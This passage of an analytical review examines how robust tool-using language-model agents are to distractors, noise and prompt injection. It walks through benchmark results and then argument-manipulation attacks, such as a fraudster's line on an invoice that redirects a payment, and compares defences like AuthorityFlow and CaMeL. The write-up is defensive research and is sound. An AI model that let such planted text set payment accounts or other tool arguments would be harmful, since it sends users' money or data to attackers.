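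The calculator's advantage is clearest with larger numbers, which make the unaided model's arithmetic much less accurate but don't affect the agent's accuracy, assuming it copies long numbers as reliably as short ones. However, larger numbers aren't an adversarial perturbation, because they change the right answer. A supplier could get a similar effect without changing the total by splitting it into forty invoice lines with odd cents. That would be an adversarial perturbation, but the agent would also have forty amounts to copy.

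The distracting sentence removes almost all of the agent's advantage because it affects the neural stage that both systems need. The agent still gets slightly more invoices right, 64 per cent against 63, but its accuracy has fallen by 32 points and the unaided model's by only 25. The agent would therefore appear about as robust as the unaided model in a study that compared accuracy under attack, but less robust in one that compared the drop.

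If the unaided model's arithmetic is nearly perfect, the calculator has almost nothing left to correct. In general, the agent is more accurate when

unaided arithmetic < formalisation × narration / understanding

The right-hand side is 0.98 for the ordinary invoice and 0.92 for the one with the distracting sentence. An unaided model that adds correctly 95 per cent of the time would therefore do worse than the agent on ordinary invoices but better on those with the distracting sentence.

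A model could plausibly do small sums almost perfectly without a tool, since DeepSeek-R1 got few of the unaltered CatAttack problems wrong. Qin and colleagues noticed that models were learning to do tasks that used to require separate tools, such as translation. As unaided models improve at a task, delegating it to a tool improves accuracy less, with or without an attacker.

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that the distracting sentence harms formalisation more than understanding. There is some reason to expect this. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) sorted models' formalisation errors into six types. Some, such as leaving out part of the question, came from misunderstanding the text. Others came from poor command of the formal language, which an unaided model doesn't need. But having to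 list the amounts might make a model consider each one and leave out the 410. If formalisation fell only to 0.80, the agent would get 79 per cent of the distracting invoices right, well above the unaided model.

### How large the neural errors are

The invented figures for formalisation and narration are optimistic for a small model. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon-H1R-7B to solve school maths problems with a calculator, then recorded where each solution first went wrong. The model solved 86.0 per cent of the problems without being attacked.

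| First error | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem or planning the solution | 4.8% |
| Writing the calculator call or handling its result | 4.3% |
| After a correct calculator result | 4.9% |

About a third of the failures thus came after the calculator had returned a correct result. The agent reached that point without an error in 90.9 per cent of problems, and then gave the right answer in 94.6 per cent of those. A calculator can't improve either figure, though a larger model might.

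Harder problems can also lead to more errors that a calculator wouldn't fix. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) examined a model without tools on Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors, which a calculator wouldn't fix, were much more common with four.

Even calculation errors don't all disappear when a model uses a tool. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) studied models predicting the output of code, and gave them tools in cases where they had made computation errors. The tools resolved 58 per cent of these failures. For Gemini 2.5, the number of failures fell from 82 to 36. An estimate of a tool's benefit based on the unaided model's arithmetic score is therefore too high, because some of the errors remain after delegation.

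### What the multiplication leaves out

If each stage's accuracy is measured only on cases where the earlier stages succeeded, the product of the accuracies is the probability that every stage succeeds. The probability of a correct final answer can be higher because errors can cancel. For example, the model might send 410 to the calculator, receive 3,010, then notice that the 410 belonged to last year's order and report 2,600. The figures from Dixit and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because the share of problems "without error" is the same as the share with a correct answer.

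The product also leaves out recovery after an error message. If the model writes "1240 euros" where the calculator expects a number, the call fails and the model can try again. *Logic-LM*, by Pan and colleagues, includes this kind of recovery. When the solver rejects a formula, the language model receives the formula, the error message and examples of common mistakes. It then revises the formula until the solver accepts it or the model reaches the limit on attempts.

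Feedback from a solver can improve a model's accuracy. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of one Mistral model in one test condition was 37 per cent without feedback, 49 per cent with the solver's error message, and 54 per cent with only the type of error.

But a solver returns errors only for formulas it can't process. *LOGIC-LM++* (2024), a later version of the system, reports that the original repair loop barely improved results after several rounds, and links this to problems with the meaning of the formulas. A calculator likewise processes a list that includes 410 without an error. Recovery therefore helps most with malformed calls, whereas a well-chosen distractor produces a valid call with the wrong contents.

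Small errors accumulate in tasks with several calls. If the agent has to write five calls and gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, all five are correct in 86 per cent of cases. An unaided model that is 90 per cent accurate per step would complete five steps correctly 59 per cent of the time. The agent can therefore be more reliable on long calculations, even if each call carries some risk.

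Finally, the accuracies are averages over texts, and an attacker can choose the text. A supplier with access to a similar assistant could test several sentences and put the most harmful one on the invoice. In the example, a distracting sentence makes the agent fail 36 per cent of the time. If the supplier tested five such sentences and their effects were independent, at least one would succeed in 89 per cent of cases. Their effects would probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but searching can make a large difference, as it did for TextFooler.

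## Do models that use tools withstand altered questions better?

The fairest test runs one model on the same original and altered questions, with and without a tool. It should report both the accuracy on the altered questions and the drop in accuracy from the originals. The experiments closest to this design use school mathematics and logic puzzles, whose answers are easy to check.

### Larger numbers

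Tools help most clearly with arithmetic. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the language model Codex write a short Python program for each word problem, which a Python interpreter ran. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The program stores the three numbers as named variables, and Python multiplies and subtracts. For comparison, Codex also attempted the problems without the interpreter, either answering at once or reasoning step by step in prose.

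The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems in which about half the numbers are integers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

| Codex | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% | −14.7 |
| Unaided, step by step | 65.6% | 23.1% | −42.5 |
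| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% | −10.8 |

Codex scored 6 points higher on the original problems when it wrote programs instead of reasoning step by step, and 38 points higher on GSM-Hard's large-number versions. Gao and colleagues also compared the model's prose reasoning on both versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had the right plan but made arithmetic errors, which a tool can remove.

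Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as single digits, so arithmetic errors can't explain the 11 points that the programs lost. The models may have translated some questions into code less accurately, and the random seven-digit numbers may have made other questions impossible, for example by having someone eat more eggs than the hens laid.

GSM-Hard makes the arithmetic harder but doesn't test adversarial perturbation. Another task in the same paper is closer to the problem of the supplier's 410 units. The model reads a list of potatoes, cabbages, tables and fridges, and has to count only the vegetables. Codex got 96.7 per cent right when it wrote programs and 73.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. It had to leave out the other items either way, and listing the items in code apparently did not make that harder. But no version of the task listed only vegetables, so the gap could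 be entirely due to better counting.

### Eight changes to a school problem

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) alters each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K in eight ways, one of which is to make the numbers larger. GPT-4 drafted the 10,552 new questions, and human annotators corrected almost a fifth of the drafts.

In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Three of the alterations change the numbers, for instance from 16 to 1,600 or from $2 to $2.50. Two change the calculation, by adding a step or by asking for the price instead of the income. Another removes a necessary fact, so the right response is to point out that it is missing. Only the last two, a rewording and an added distractor, leave the right answer unchanged, so only these are adversarial perturbations in the strict sense.

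The distractor in Janet's case is well designed. She feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbour gives her two eggs to replace them. A program that includes both events still returns the right answer, while one that includes only the parrot returns an answer that is $4 too low.

Li and colleagues measured robustness as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

loss = 1 − (accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on original questions)

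The table compares some of their models that reason in prose with models of the same size that write programs.

| Size | Reasons in prose | Loss | Writes programs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, general | LLaMA-2: 25.4% → 16.6% | 34.8% | CodeLlama: 35.9% → 21.7% | 39.7% |
| 13B, trained on maths | MetaMath: 70.8% → 48.6% | 31.4% | SEGO: 72.5% → 49.3% | 32.0% |
| 70B, trained on maths | MetaMath: 82.1% → 59.4% | 27.7% | MAmmoTH: 75.9% → 53.4% | 29.6% |

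The models that write programs lost a slightly larger share of their score in every row, but CodeLlama still answered more of the altered questions correctly than LLaMA-2 because it started from a higher score. Li and colleagues infer that models writing only programs need guidance in natural language to be robust. The evidence for this is thin because no row compares the same model with and without a tool. CodeLlama is LLaMA-2 with further training on code, and the maths models learned from different sets of examples. Either of these could explain a difference of one or two points.

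*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) summarises the losses by type of alteration. When the numbers changed, program-based models lost 11.8 per cent of their accuracy and prose models lost 14.0 per cent. With distractors, program-based models lost 40.6 to 43.9 per cent and prose models lost 31.8 to 39.4 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if tools fix the arithmetic but leave the model to interpret the question. It doesn't explain why program-based models did worse than prose models on distractors, and differences in training are a possible cause.

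### Logic puzzles and a theorem prover

Deductive logic offers a cleaner test of distractors than arithmetic, because an extra premise can never undo a proof. If a set of premises proves that Jill goes home, it still proves it after someone adds that all dresses are clothes. A calculator's result, however, can change if the model enters an irrelevant number.

*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* compared three methods on 520 questions from LogicBench, which tests whether a conclusion follows from a short text. Seven language models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or translated the text into formulas for Vampire, a deterministic theorem prover. The comparison should favour the tool. When a syntax error made the formulas unreadable, the system answered true or false at random.

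The experimenters put three kinds of irrelevant sentence before the text: facts from Wikipedia, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", and tautologies such as "True is not false". They also wrote counterfactual versions, which negate one premise so that it contradicts common sense and reverses the right answer. For example, a text might state that all men are immortal. Combining the two kinds of change gave seven altered versions of the test.

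Averaged over the seven models, both unaided methods stayed at 73 to 74 per cent under all three kinds of noise. The prover method started at about the same level and fell by 4 to 11 per cent. The figures for GPT-4o-mini, one of the strongest models tested, show where the loss came from.

| GPT-4o-mini | Step by step | With prover | Formulas the prover could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 80% | 84% | 98% |
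| Wikipedia facts added | 80% | 82% | 96% |
| Logical statements added | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Tautologies added | 82% | 79% | 87% |
| Counterfactual premise | 68% | 64% | 99% |
| Counterfactual premise and logical statements | 68% | 56% | 69% |

With logical statements added, a quarter of the translations became unreadable. GPT-4o-mini answered 80 per cent of the readable ones correctly, and guessing gets half of the rest right:

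0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.72

That is almost exactly the measured score. The models tried to translate the added sentences because they look like premises, and a syntax error in an irrelevant sentence can make the whole set of formulas unreadable. Translating the sentences correctly or leaving them out would have done no harm. The Wikipedia facts did little damage, probably because the models identified them as irrelevant to the proof. Tautologies caused trouble because they need symbols for "true" and "false", which the notation did not define. Adding more logical statements lowered accuracy further, but adding more tautologies did no more harm than adding one.

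Much of this loss depends on what the system does when translation fails. If it switched to step-by-step reasoning instead of guessing, and the unreadable cases were no harder than the others, GPT-4o-mini would score 0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.81, or about 80 per cent, almost the same as without the prover. The experimenters had the system guess at random to keep the methods separate, and they suggest informal reasoning as a fallback. Random guessing makes the results of weaker models hard to interpret. Gemma-2 9B wrote readable formulas for 41 per cent of the original texts but only 4 per cent of those with logical statements, so its score on the texts with logical statements came mostly from random guesses.

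The notation the model wrote in also affected accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 12 points higher on the original texts when it wrote in TPTP, a format designed for theorem provers, than in textbook logic. With Wikipedia facts added, it still reached 84 per cent in TPTP, compared with 75 per cent for its own step-by-step reasoning. No notation was best for all models, but whether a model does better with a tool or without one can evidently depend on an interface detail such as notation.

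Counterfactual premises, by contrast, lowered the average accuracy of all the methods by 12 to 13 per cent, while the share of readable formulas stayed the same or rose. The prover was therefore working from well-formed formulas that misstated the text. The error arose when the model translated the sentence and apparently lost the "not". An unaided model can make the same mistake while reasoning, which would explain why using the prover did not reduce the drop in accuracy.

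Part of that fall may come from the different share of "no" answers in the test sets. In the original set, 340 of the 520 right answers are "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 65 per cent. The counterfactual sets have 160 questions with equal numbers of each answer, so the same model would score 50 per cent. Models that lean towards "no" would therefore lose accuracy even if the counterfactual premises didn't make the questions harder for them.

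Error messages helped little, as in *LOGIC-LM++*. They let the tool read more of the formulas, but no model's accuracy improved consistently, so many of the corrected formulas must still have been wrong.

### Small changes to easy problems

The models in these studies are old or small, and most were poor at arithmetic. Kutakh repeated the comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer and much more accurate. Kutakh sampled 1,000 altered questions from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a dataset made by turning GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers, and paired each question with its original.

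Haiku attempted each pair of original and altered questions in three ways. It reasoned step by step without a tool, wrote a single program as in PAL, and wrote code one step at a time, seeing each result before continuing. Kutakh expected the single program to be the most robust method. A question "broke" if the model solved only the original version and was "fixed" if it solved only the altered one.

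| Method | Original | Altered | Broke | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no tool | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 (1.8%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 (3.1%) | 14 (1.4%) |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 (2.5%) | 11 (1.1%) |

The unaided model did best on every measure, but not by much. The single program broke 13 more questions than unaided reasoning and fixed 9 more, so its net loss was larger by 4 questions in 1,000. A chi-squared test on the three methods gave p = .096. If the methods were equally robust and the test's assumptions held, differences at least this large would occur in about one experiment in ten.

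The test treats the three groups as independent, but all three methods answered the same questions. If the methods tend to fail on the same questions, ignoring this makes real differences harder to detect. A better test would count the questions on which one method failed and another did not.

A second problem works in the opposite direction. Many of the 1,000 questions share a template with others, so they aren't separate evidence. All three methods had solved the original Problem 91 nearly perfectly, but the code-based methods failed on 9 of its 11 variants, while unaided reasoning failed on 2. If each code-based method failed on those 9, and all the failures count as breaks, removing this template would leave 16 breaks for unaided reasoning, 22 for the single program and 16 for code in steps. Problem 91 would then account for the whole gap between unaided reasoning and code in steps, and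 about half of the gap between unaided reasoning and the single program.

The problem about Allan's cannoli is ambiguous. He has 40 cannoli, buys 60 more, and also buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That number could be the 60 he bought or the 100 he now owns. A method marked wrong on this problem may only have chosen the other reading.

Problem 45 raises similar doubts. Pat's flower bed is 111 feet long, each flower is 12 inches wide, and she has to leave 1.5 feet between plants. All three methods answered about $162 every time, which counts as wrong because the dataset's answer is $342. But allowing 2.5 feet for each plant and its gap gives $162, whereas getting $342 requires ignoring the width of the flowers. When accuracy is above 95 per cent, a few questions like this can make up a good part of the remaining errors. Kutakh suggests giving such problems to people to see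 whether the model or the question is at fault.

Showing the model intermediate results did not make it correct a misreading. In Problem 72, a man writes letters to three pen pals, and the right answer is 3 hours a week. The original question occurs eight times in the sample, once for each variant. Haiku answered 6 hours all eight times when it wrote code in steps, probably because it counted the letters he receives as well as those he sends. With the same method it solved five of the eight variants, presumably 5 of the method's 11 "fixed" questions.

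Memorised answers could also have favoured the unaided model. GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku's training data ended. A model that remembers an answer can give it directly, but to get the same answer from Python it still has to write a working program.

The most useful result is probably the accuracy on the original questions. In 2022, Codex scored 6 points higher when it wrote programs than when it reasoned step by step. Haiku scored slightly higher without programs, so Python had no arithmetic weakness left to correct. On problems this easy, a tool adds a formalisation step for little benefit. The experiment can't show what happens with harder calculations, and Kutakh did not use the part of GSM-Symbolic that adds irrelevant clauses. According to his summary, those clauses lowered the accuracy of unaided models by up to 65 per cent, so they would have tested both approaches more severely.

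### Repairing the formalisation

If most of the remaining errors arise in formalisation, a system could write several versions and discard the bad ones. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, do this for logic puzzles. Their system works as follows:

1. The language model drafts up to 20 different plans in plain language, each listing the objects, the constraints and how to express them.
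2. It writes one solver program for each plan, and repairs syntax errors with the help of the solver's messages.
3. The solver tests every answer option against each program.
4. The system discards any program that allows no option or more than one, because the question should have exactly one right answer.
5. The remaining programs vote.

The hardest of their four tests is AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the admission test for American law schools. For a system that gives no answer when all its programs fail, accuracy is again a product:

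accuracy = share of questions with a valid program × accuracy on those questions

GPT-4 scored 35.1 per cent on these puzzles with step-by-step reasoning alone. With *Logic-LM*, the 2023 system that pairs a language model with a solver, it scored 19.6 per cent (0.326 × 0.600), and with Draft-and-Prune it scored 78.4 per cent (0.917 × 0.855). Using a solver therefore lowered the score or raised it substantially, depending on the formalisation method.

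Discarding programs raised accuracy more than voting did. With 20 drafts and no discarding, accuracy was 45.1 per cent, and going from 10 drafts to 20 added less than one point. Ni and colleagues attribute this to programs that ran without errors but contradicted themselves or left the answer undetermined. Voting can't correct for such programs if they make up a large share of the drafts.

The gain shrinks as the unaided model improves. The next table gives results on AR-LSAT for three other models, with 10 drafts per question.

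| Model | Step by step | Draft-and-Prune |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

None of these puzzles was altered, so the results show higher accuracy but not higher robustness. The method is more likely to withstand a distractor that causes different misreadings across drafts, because those drafts tend to contain contradictions or split the vote. It would fail if the distractor led most drafts to the same internally consistent misreading, since they would pass every check and outvote the correct drafts.

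The method also needs a list of answer options with exactly one correct entry. An invoice has no such list, and a total that includes the 410 looks as well defined as the right one. Taking a majority vote across several drafts on which amounts to include would still help if only a minority of them wrongly included the 410.

### Noise in longer tasks

Real agents make many calls, and users and tools can be unreliable even when no one is attacking the system. In *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) shortened or lengthened users' requests to two agents, one based on GPT-3.5 and the other on a DeepSeek model. The success rate fell in all eight comparisons, usually by 2 to 5 percentage points. The only statistically significant drop was from 41 to 32 per cent, for the DeepSeek agent with longer requests.

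Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 models under heavier noise. User requests became vague, contradictory or cluttered with irrelevant detail, and tool calls failed or returned incomplete, padded or false results. The noise was meant to leave every task solvable. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8 per cent of its original value across all tasks. The table shows results for five agents on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

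| Agent | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 58% | 50% | 31% |

Tool noise did more damage than user noise in all five. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often use general knowledge to guess what a muddled request means, but has no other source for the facts a tool should have returned. Failed calls were the most harmful type of tool noise. Comparisons on school problems don't show this drawback of delegation, because Python always ran.

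The benchmark doesn't test models without tools, and hardly could, since changing a customer's booking requires a tool. It therefore measures how fragile agents are, but not whether tools make them more or less fragile.

Wang and colleagues also report that stronger reasoning doesn't make agents more robust, and that thinking models are often less robust than others. Their own scores only partly support this. Of the seven models tested on τ²-bench both with and without thinking, five lost a smaller share of their accuracy to tool noise when thinking was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22 per cent with thinking and 32 per cent without. The other two, both Gemini models, lost only slightly more with thinking.

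Training can reduce the losses. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on tasks in which up to half of the attempts contained noise, and made the noise harsher as the models improved. On AgentNoiseBench's noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 31.1 per cent before training, 37.7 per cent after ordinary training with the same algorithm, and 43.2 per cent after training with noise. The models also improved on tasks without noise, so some of the gain is general skill. The training noise was also much the same in type as the test noise, so the results are little evidence of how the models would cope with unfamiliar noise.

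### Random changes and deliberate ones

GSM-Hard uses random numbers, a program drew the noise for LogicBench from fixed collections, and templates produced the GSM-Symbolic variants. GSM-Plus targets known weaknesses, but its questions are the same for every model. These tests therefore measure the effect of the average alteration, not the worst one that an attacker, such as a supplier who wants to mislead an assistant, could find.

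AgentNoiseBench goes a step further. A language model G writes the noise under an instruction θ, and a search looks for the instruction that does the most damage to a reference agent:

θ* = argmax over θ of damage(reference agent, G(x; θ)), provided that the task remains solvable

Here x is a user's message or a tool's result. Wang and colleagues name o3 as an example of a reference agent. They then froze the instruction and used it on all 24 models, so the noise was optimised, but not against most of the models tested.

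If o3 was the reference, the search does not seem to have found weaknesses specific to it. On τ²-bench, o3 lost 19 per cent of its accuracy under tool noise, less than the other four agents in the table, and only 3 per cent under user noise. The search may have found noise that harms agents in general, or o3 may be unusually robust. A separate search for each agent could do more harm to all of them, as it did when TextFooler tailored its synonyms to BERT.

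The kind of failure such a search produces matters as much as the number of failures. An attacker who wants to be overpaid will look for a sentence that leads to a valid call with the wrong amount, rather than one that causes an error the host program can detect. An average score on altered questions counts each as one wrong answer.

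## How can an attacker change which tool is called and with what arguments?

An attacker can steal a payment by changing the account it goes to and leaving the invoice's total alone. Suppose a fraudster breaks into the supplier's mailbox and adds a line to the invoice that gives a different bank account. The assistant finds the three amounts, the calculator returns 2,600, and the model calls the payment service with the right amount and the fraudster's account number. This is argument manipulation, and determinism doesn't protect against it, because the payment service does exactly what the model requests even when the account number is wrong.

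### Why checking the call's format doesn't help

The payment service's schema might require a number for the amount and a string in the format of an account number. Both of these calls satisfy it:

pay(amount = 2600, account = the supplier's account)

pay(amount = 2600, account = the fraudster's account)

The calls that pay the supplier and the fraudster have the same form, and neither records whom the user meant to pay. The host checks only the call, so its check can't detect the wrong one. Check digits in the account number don't help, since they catch typing errors and the fraudster's account is real. A list of approved accounts would let the host distinguish the calls, but someone has to compile it from a source other than the invoice, and it would block the first payment to every new supplier.

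*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, distinguishes argument manipulation from *tool hijack*, where the agent calls a tool of the attacker's choice. A hijacked agent may do something visibly out of place, such as sending an email when the user only wanted a summary, whereas in argument manipulation the expected tool runs at the expected moment. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a case very close to the invoice. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and text from another source leads the agent to propose sending the money to a different account. A filter that checks only the tool's name accepts both transfers.

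In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 200 attacks on calls to email, calendar, file and database tools, corrupting only the arguments. Because the attacks didn't change which tool was called, all 200 passed both a list of permitted tools and a check that the tool matched the action the user had requested.

Their way of sorting arguments is more informative. They call an argument *authority-bearing* if changing it can change who receives something, which resource the call reaches, or whose authority it uses. An email's recipient and a file's path qualify, but an email's body doesn't. In the payment call, the account number clearly qualifies but the amount doesn't, although paying 26,000 instead of 2,600 would do a lot of harm.

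### Values from content the agent reads

An agent sometimes has to take arguments from outside content. An assistant that pays invoices has to get the amount from the invoice, and in an example from Li, Cao and Xiao, a website emails the user a login code that the agent has to read and enter. Forbidding all such arguments would block these tasks, so a workable defence has to decide which source may set which argument. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, recommends tracing the source of each argument as well as the choice of tool.

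*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures this attack most directly. Its attacker can write text, such as an email, a review or the note on a bank transfer, that the agent will read during a legitimate task. The attacker may know the user's task and the tools' public descriptions, but can't change the user's request, the tools, or protected records such as a stored list of payees. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that the host executes.

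The FactAuthBench test set extends the AgentDojo environment and has 144 cases from AgentDojo's four settings: banking, the messaging service Slack, travel and office work. Each case pairs a clean run with an attacked run of the same task. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 134 of the 144 cases (93.06 per cent) when the agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, and in 83 (57.64 per cent) on the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o often resisted the planted value and still did the task, completing 40 of the attacked tasks correctly, against 5 for Qwen. It completed slightly fewer of the clean tasks than Qwen, but that doesn't explain the difference in attack success.

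Wang and colleagues then compared eight defences, including their own, AuthorityFlow. Sandwiching and Spotlighting add reminders or markings to the text the model reads. MELON and AttriGuard rerun the agent under altered conditions to check whether outside text caused a call. IPIGuard and DRIFT restrict the agent to a plan, and CaMeL uses fixed policies to control where outside data may flow. In the table, "utility under attack" is the share of users' tasks that the agent completed despite the attack.

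| Defence | Attack success: Qwen | Attack success: GPT-4o | Benign utility: Qwen | Benign utility: GPT-4o | Utility under attack: Qwen | Utility under attack: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 57.64% | 90.28% | 81.94% | 3.47% | 27.78% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 43.06% | 86.81% | 79.17% | 2.78% | 25.00% |
| AttriGuard | 73.61% | 46.53% | 86.11% | 76.39% | 14.58% | 34.03% |
| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 52.08% | 91.67% | 83.33% | 20.83% | 34.72% |
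| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 59.72% | 92.36% | 84.72% | 25.69% | 30.56% |
| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 67.36% | 70.83% | 81.94% | 16.67% | 20.14% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 37.50% | 86.11% | 79.86% | 44.44% | 36.81% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 5.56% | 82.64% | 73.61% | 27.08% | 20.83% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 5.56% | 84.72% | 75.00% | 58.33% | 60.42% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 2.08% | 43.75% | 39.58% | 29.17% | 26.39% |

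The four defences that change the prompt or rerun the agent still let about 70 to 80 per cent of the attacks on Qwen succeed. They look for an instruction or an unexpected action, and this attack needs neither. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in more cases with IPIGuard (97) than with no defence (83).

CaMeL was by far the safest on Qwen, letting through a single attack, but it completed only 63 of the 144 clean tasks. AuthorityFlow let through 13 attacks and completed 119 clean tasks. Which is better depends on how often attacks occur and what they cost. Suppose that these rates carry over to practice and that one task in a hundred comes under attack. CaMeL then prevents 12 more successful attacks per 144 attacked tasks, at the price of 56 more failures per 144 ordinary ones. It is worth choosing only if a successful attack costs more than about 460 failed tasks:

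(0.99 × 56) / (0.01 × 12) ≈ 460

For a misdirected payment of 2,600, CaMeL saves money if finishing a failed task by hand costs less than about 5.60. An office that handles large transfers might well accept that trade-off, but one that mostly books meetings wouldn't.

Blocking a bad call also leaves the user's task undone. AuthorityFlow on its own completed 39 of the attacked tasks on Qwen, slightly fewer than CaMeL's 42. Wang and colleagues therefore added an optional repair step, which proposes a new value and checks it the same way before the call runs. This raised the number of completed tasks to 84 without letting any more attacks through.

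### May this source set this value?

AuthorityFlow checks each important argument before the host executes the call. It works in three stages:

1. It divides everything the agent has read into passages that have one origin and that the same people can change. From the user's request and the tools' descriptions, it then decides which passages may determine which facts. It fixes these permissions before it looks at the proposed arguments, so the arguments can't influence them.
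2. For each argument, it lists the facts needed to arrive at the value, and finds the passages that support each fact.
3. It accepts a fact f only if the evidence E passes two tests:

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f)

S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and Auth is 1 if every passage in the evidence is allowed to determine the fact. The sign ∧ means "and". An argument passes if all its facts pass, and the call runs only if all its important arguments pass.

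Suppose the user has paid the supplier before, and the bank keeps a protected record of payees. The invoice is then allowed to determine the amount, but only the payee record is allowed to determine the account. The fraudster's line supports the new account number, so S is 1. But the line isn't allowed to determine the account, so Auth is 0 and AuthorityFlow blocks the payment. A line in the invoice claiming to be an official update from the bank wouldn't help the fraudster, because a passage can't raise its own authority.

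On Qwen, removing only the test of the source raised attack success from 9.03 to 62.50 per cent, presumably because an attacker's text usually supports the attacker's value. Removing only the test of support raised it to 28.47 per cent. Wang and colleagues also replaced the task-specific permissions with a fixed level of trust for each source. Attack success hardly changed, but benign utility fell from 82.64 to 59.72 per cent. A single level of trust can't express that an invoice is the proper source for an amount but a poor source for an account number.

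The method helps less when the supplier is new. If the user says "Pay this invoice", the invoice is then the only available source for the account. If AuthorityFlow lets the invoice determine the account, the fraudster's line passes too, and if it doesn't, the assistant can't pay any new supplier. A careful clerk would phone the supplier on a number found somewhere other than the invoice.

### When a language model does the judging

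A language model decides what S and Auth are in the formula, so the result depends on how well that model judges. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, attack success was 9.03 per cent when the same model did the judging, 15.28 per cent with GPT-4o as judge and 24.31 per cent with Llama-3.3-70B. Benign utility fell in the same order, to 62.50 per cent with Llama. The judging model also has to read the attacker's text to assess it, which gives the attacker a second neural model to mislead. Wang and colleagues list its resistance to adversarial reasoning as future work.

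Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Judges Follow the Reference* that such judges make systematic errors. They tested models that score whether a proposed argument value is right. In one test, an earlier tool result contained the correct value and seven wrong ones. They measured how well each judge ranked correct values above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. All four judges scored above 91 when they could read the passage with the correct value. When the experimenters cut the input before that passage but left a wrong value visible, all four scored below 50, meaning they ranked the visible wrong value above the correct one more often than not.

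When three of the judges then received the full history, all three recovered to above 98. So a verifier for the invoice assistant would need the payee record in its input, not just the last few messages. But the full history also contains the attacker's text. In another test, Ma and colleagues gave the judges extracts that happened to contain a wrong value. Three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2. None of these values came from an attacker, and the judges, unlike AuthorityFlow, did not test the source separately. Still, the results suggest that anyone who can get a value into the text can easily satisfy the test of support.

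Judges that rely on visible text also reject good calls. When a user doesn't mention an argument and the tool's schema supplies a default, the default is often correct. All seven judges in the study accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values from the conversation.

### Trusted sources can supply the wrong value

Tracking each value's provenance, or where it came from, isn't enough to catch wrong arguments either. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane describe a user who asks an agent to send a report to "my manager". Nobody has injected anything, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. In 50 cases of this kind, checking provenance alone let every wrong value through.

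A second check, which compares each value with what the user authorised, blocked all 50. On the main set of 200 corrupted calls, the provenance check alone let through 101 and the full system let through 24. All 24 changed the subject of an email, the description of an event or the text of a file. An attacker could still place a fraudulent message in an email that goes to the right person.

Those figures come from favourable conditions. The benchmark supplied correct labels for what the user wanted and for which documents contained an injection. It also supplied the corrupted calls, so the attacks didn't have to deceive a model. When Ameur and colleagues had a live model propose the calls, 110 attacks produced 17 corrupted calls, and the system blocked all of them. That rate of about 15 per cent is far below the 93 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured on Qwen. The attacks, tasks and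 models all differ, so neither figure is a general rate for argument manipulation.

### Descriptions that win the choice of tool

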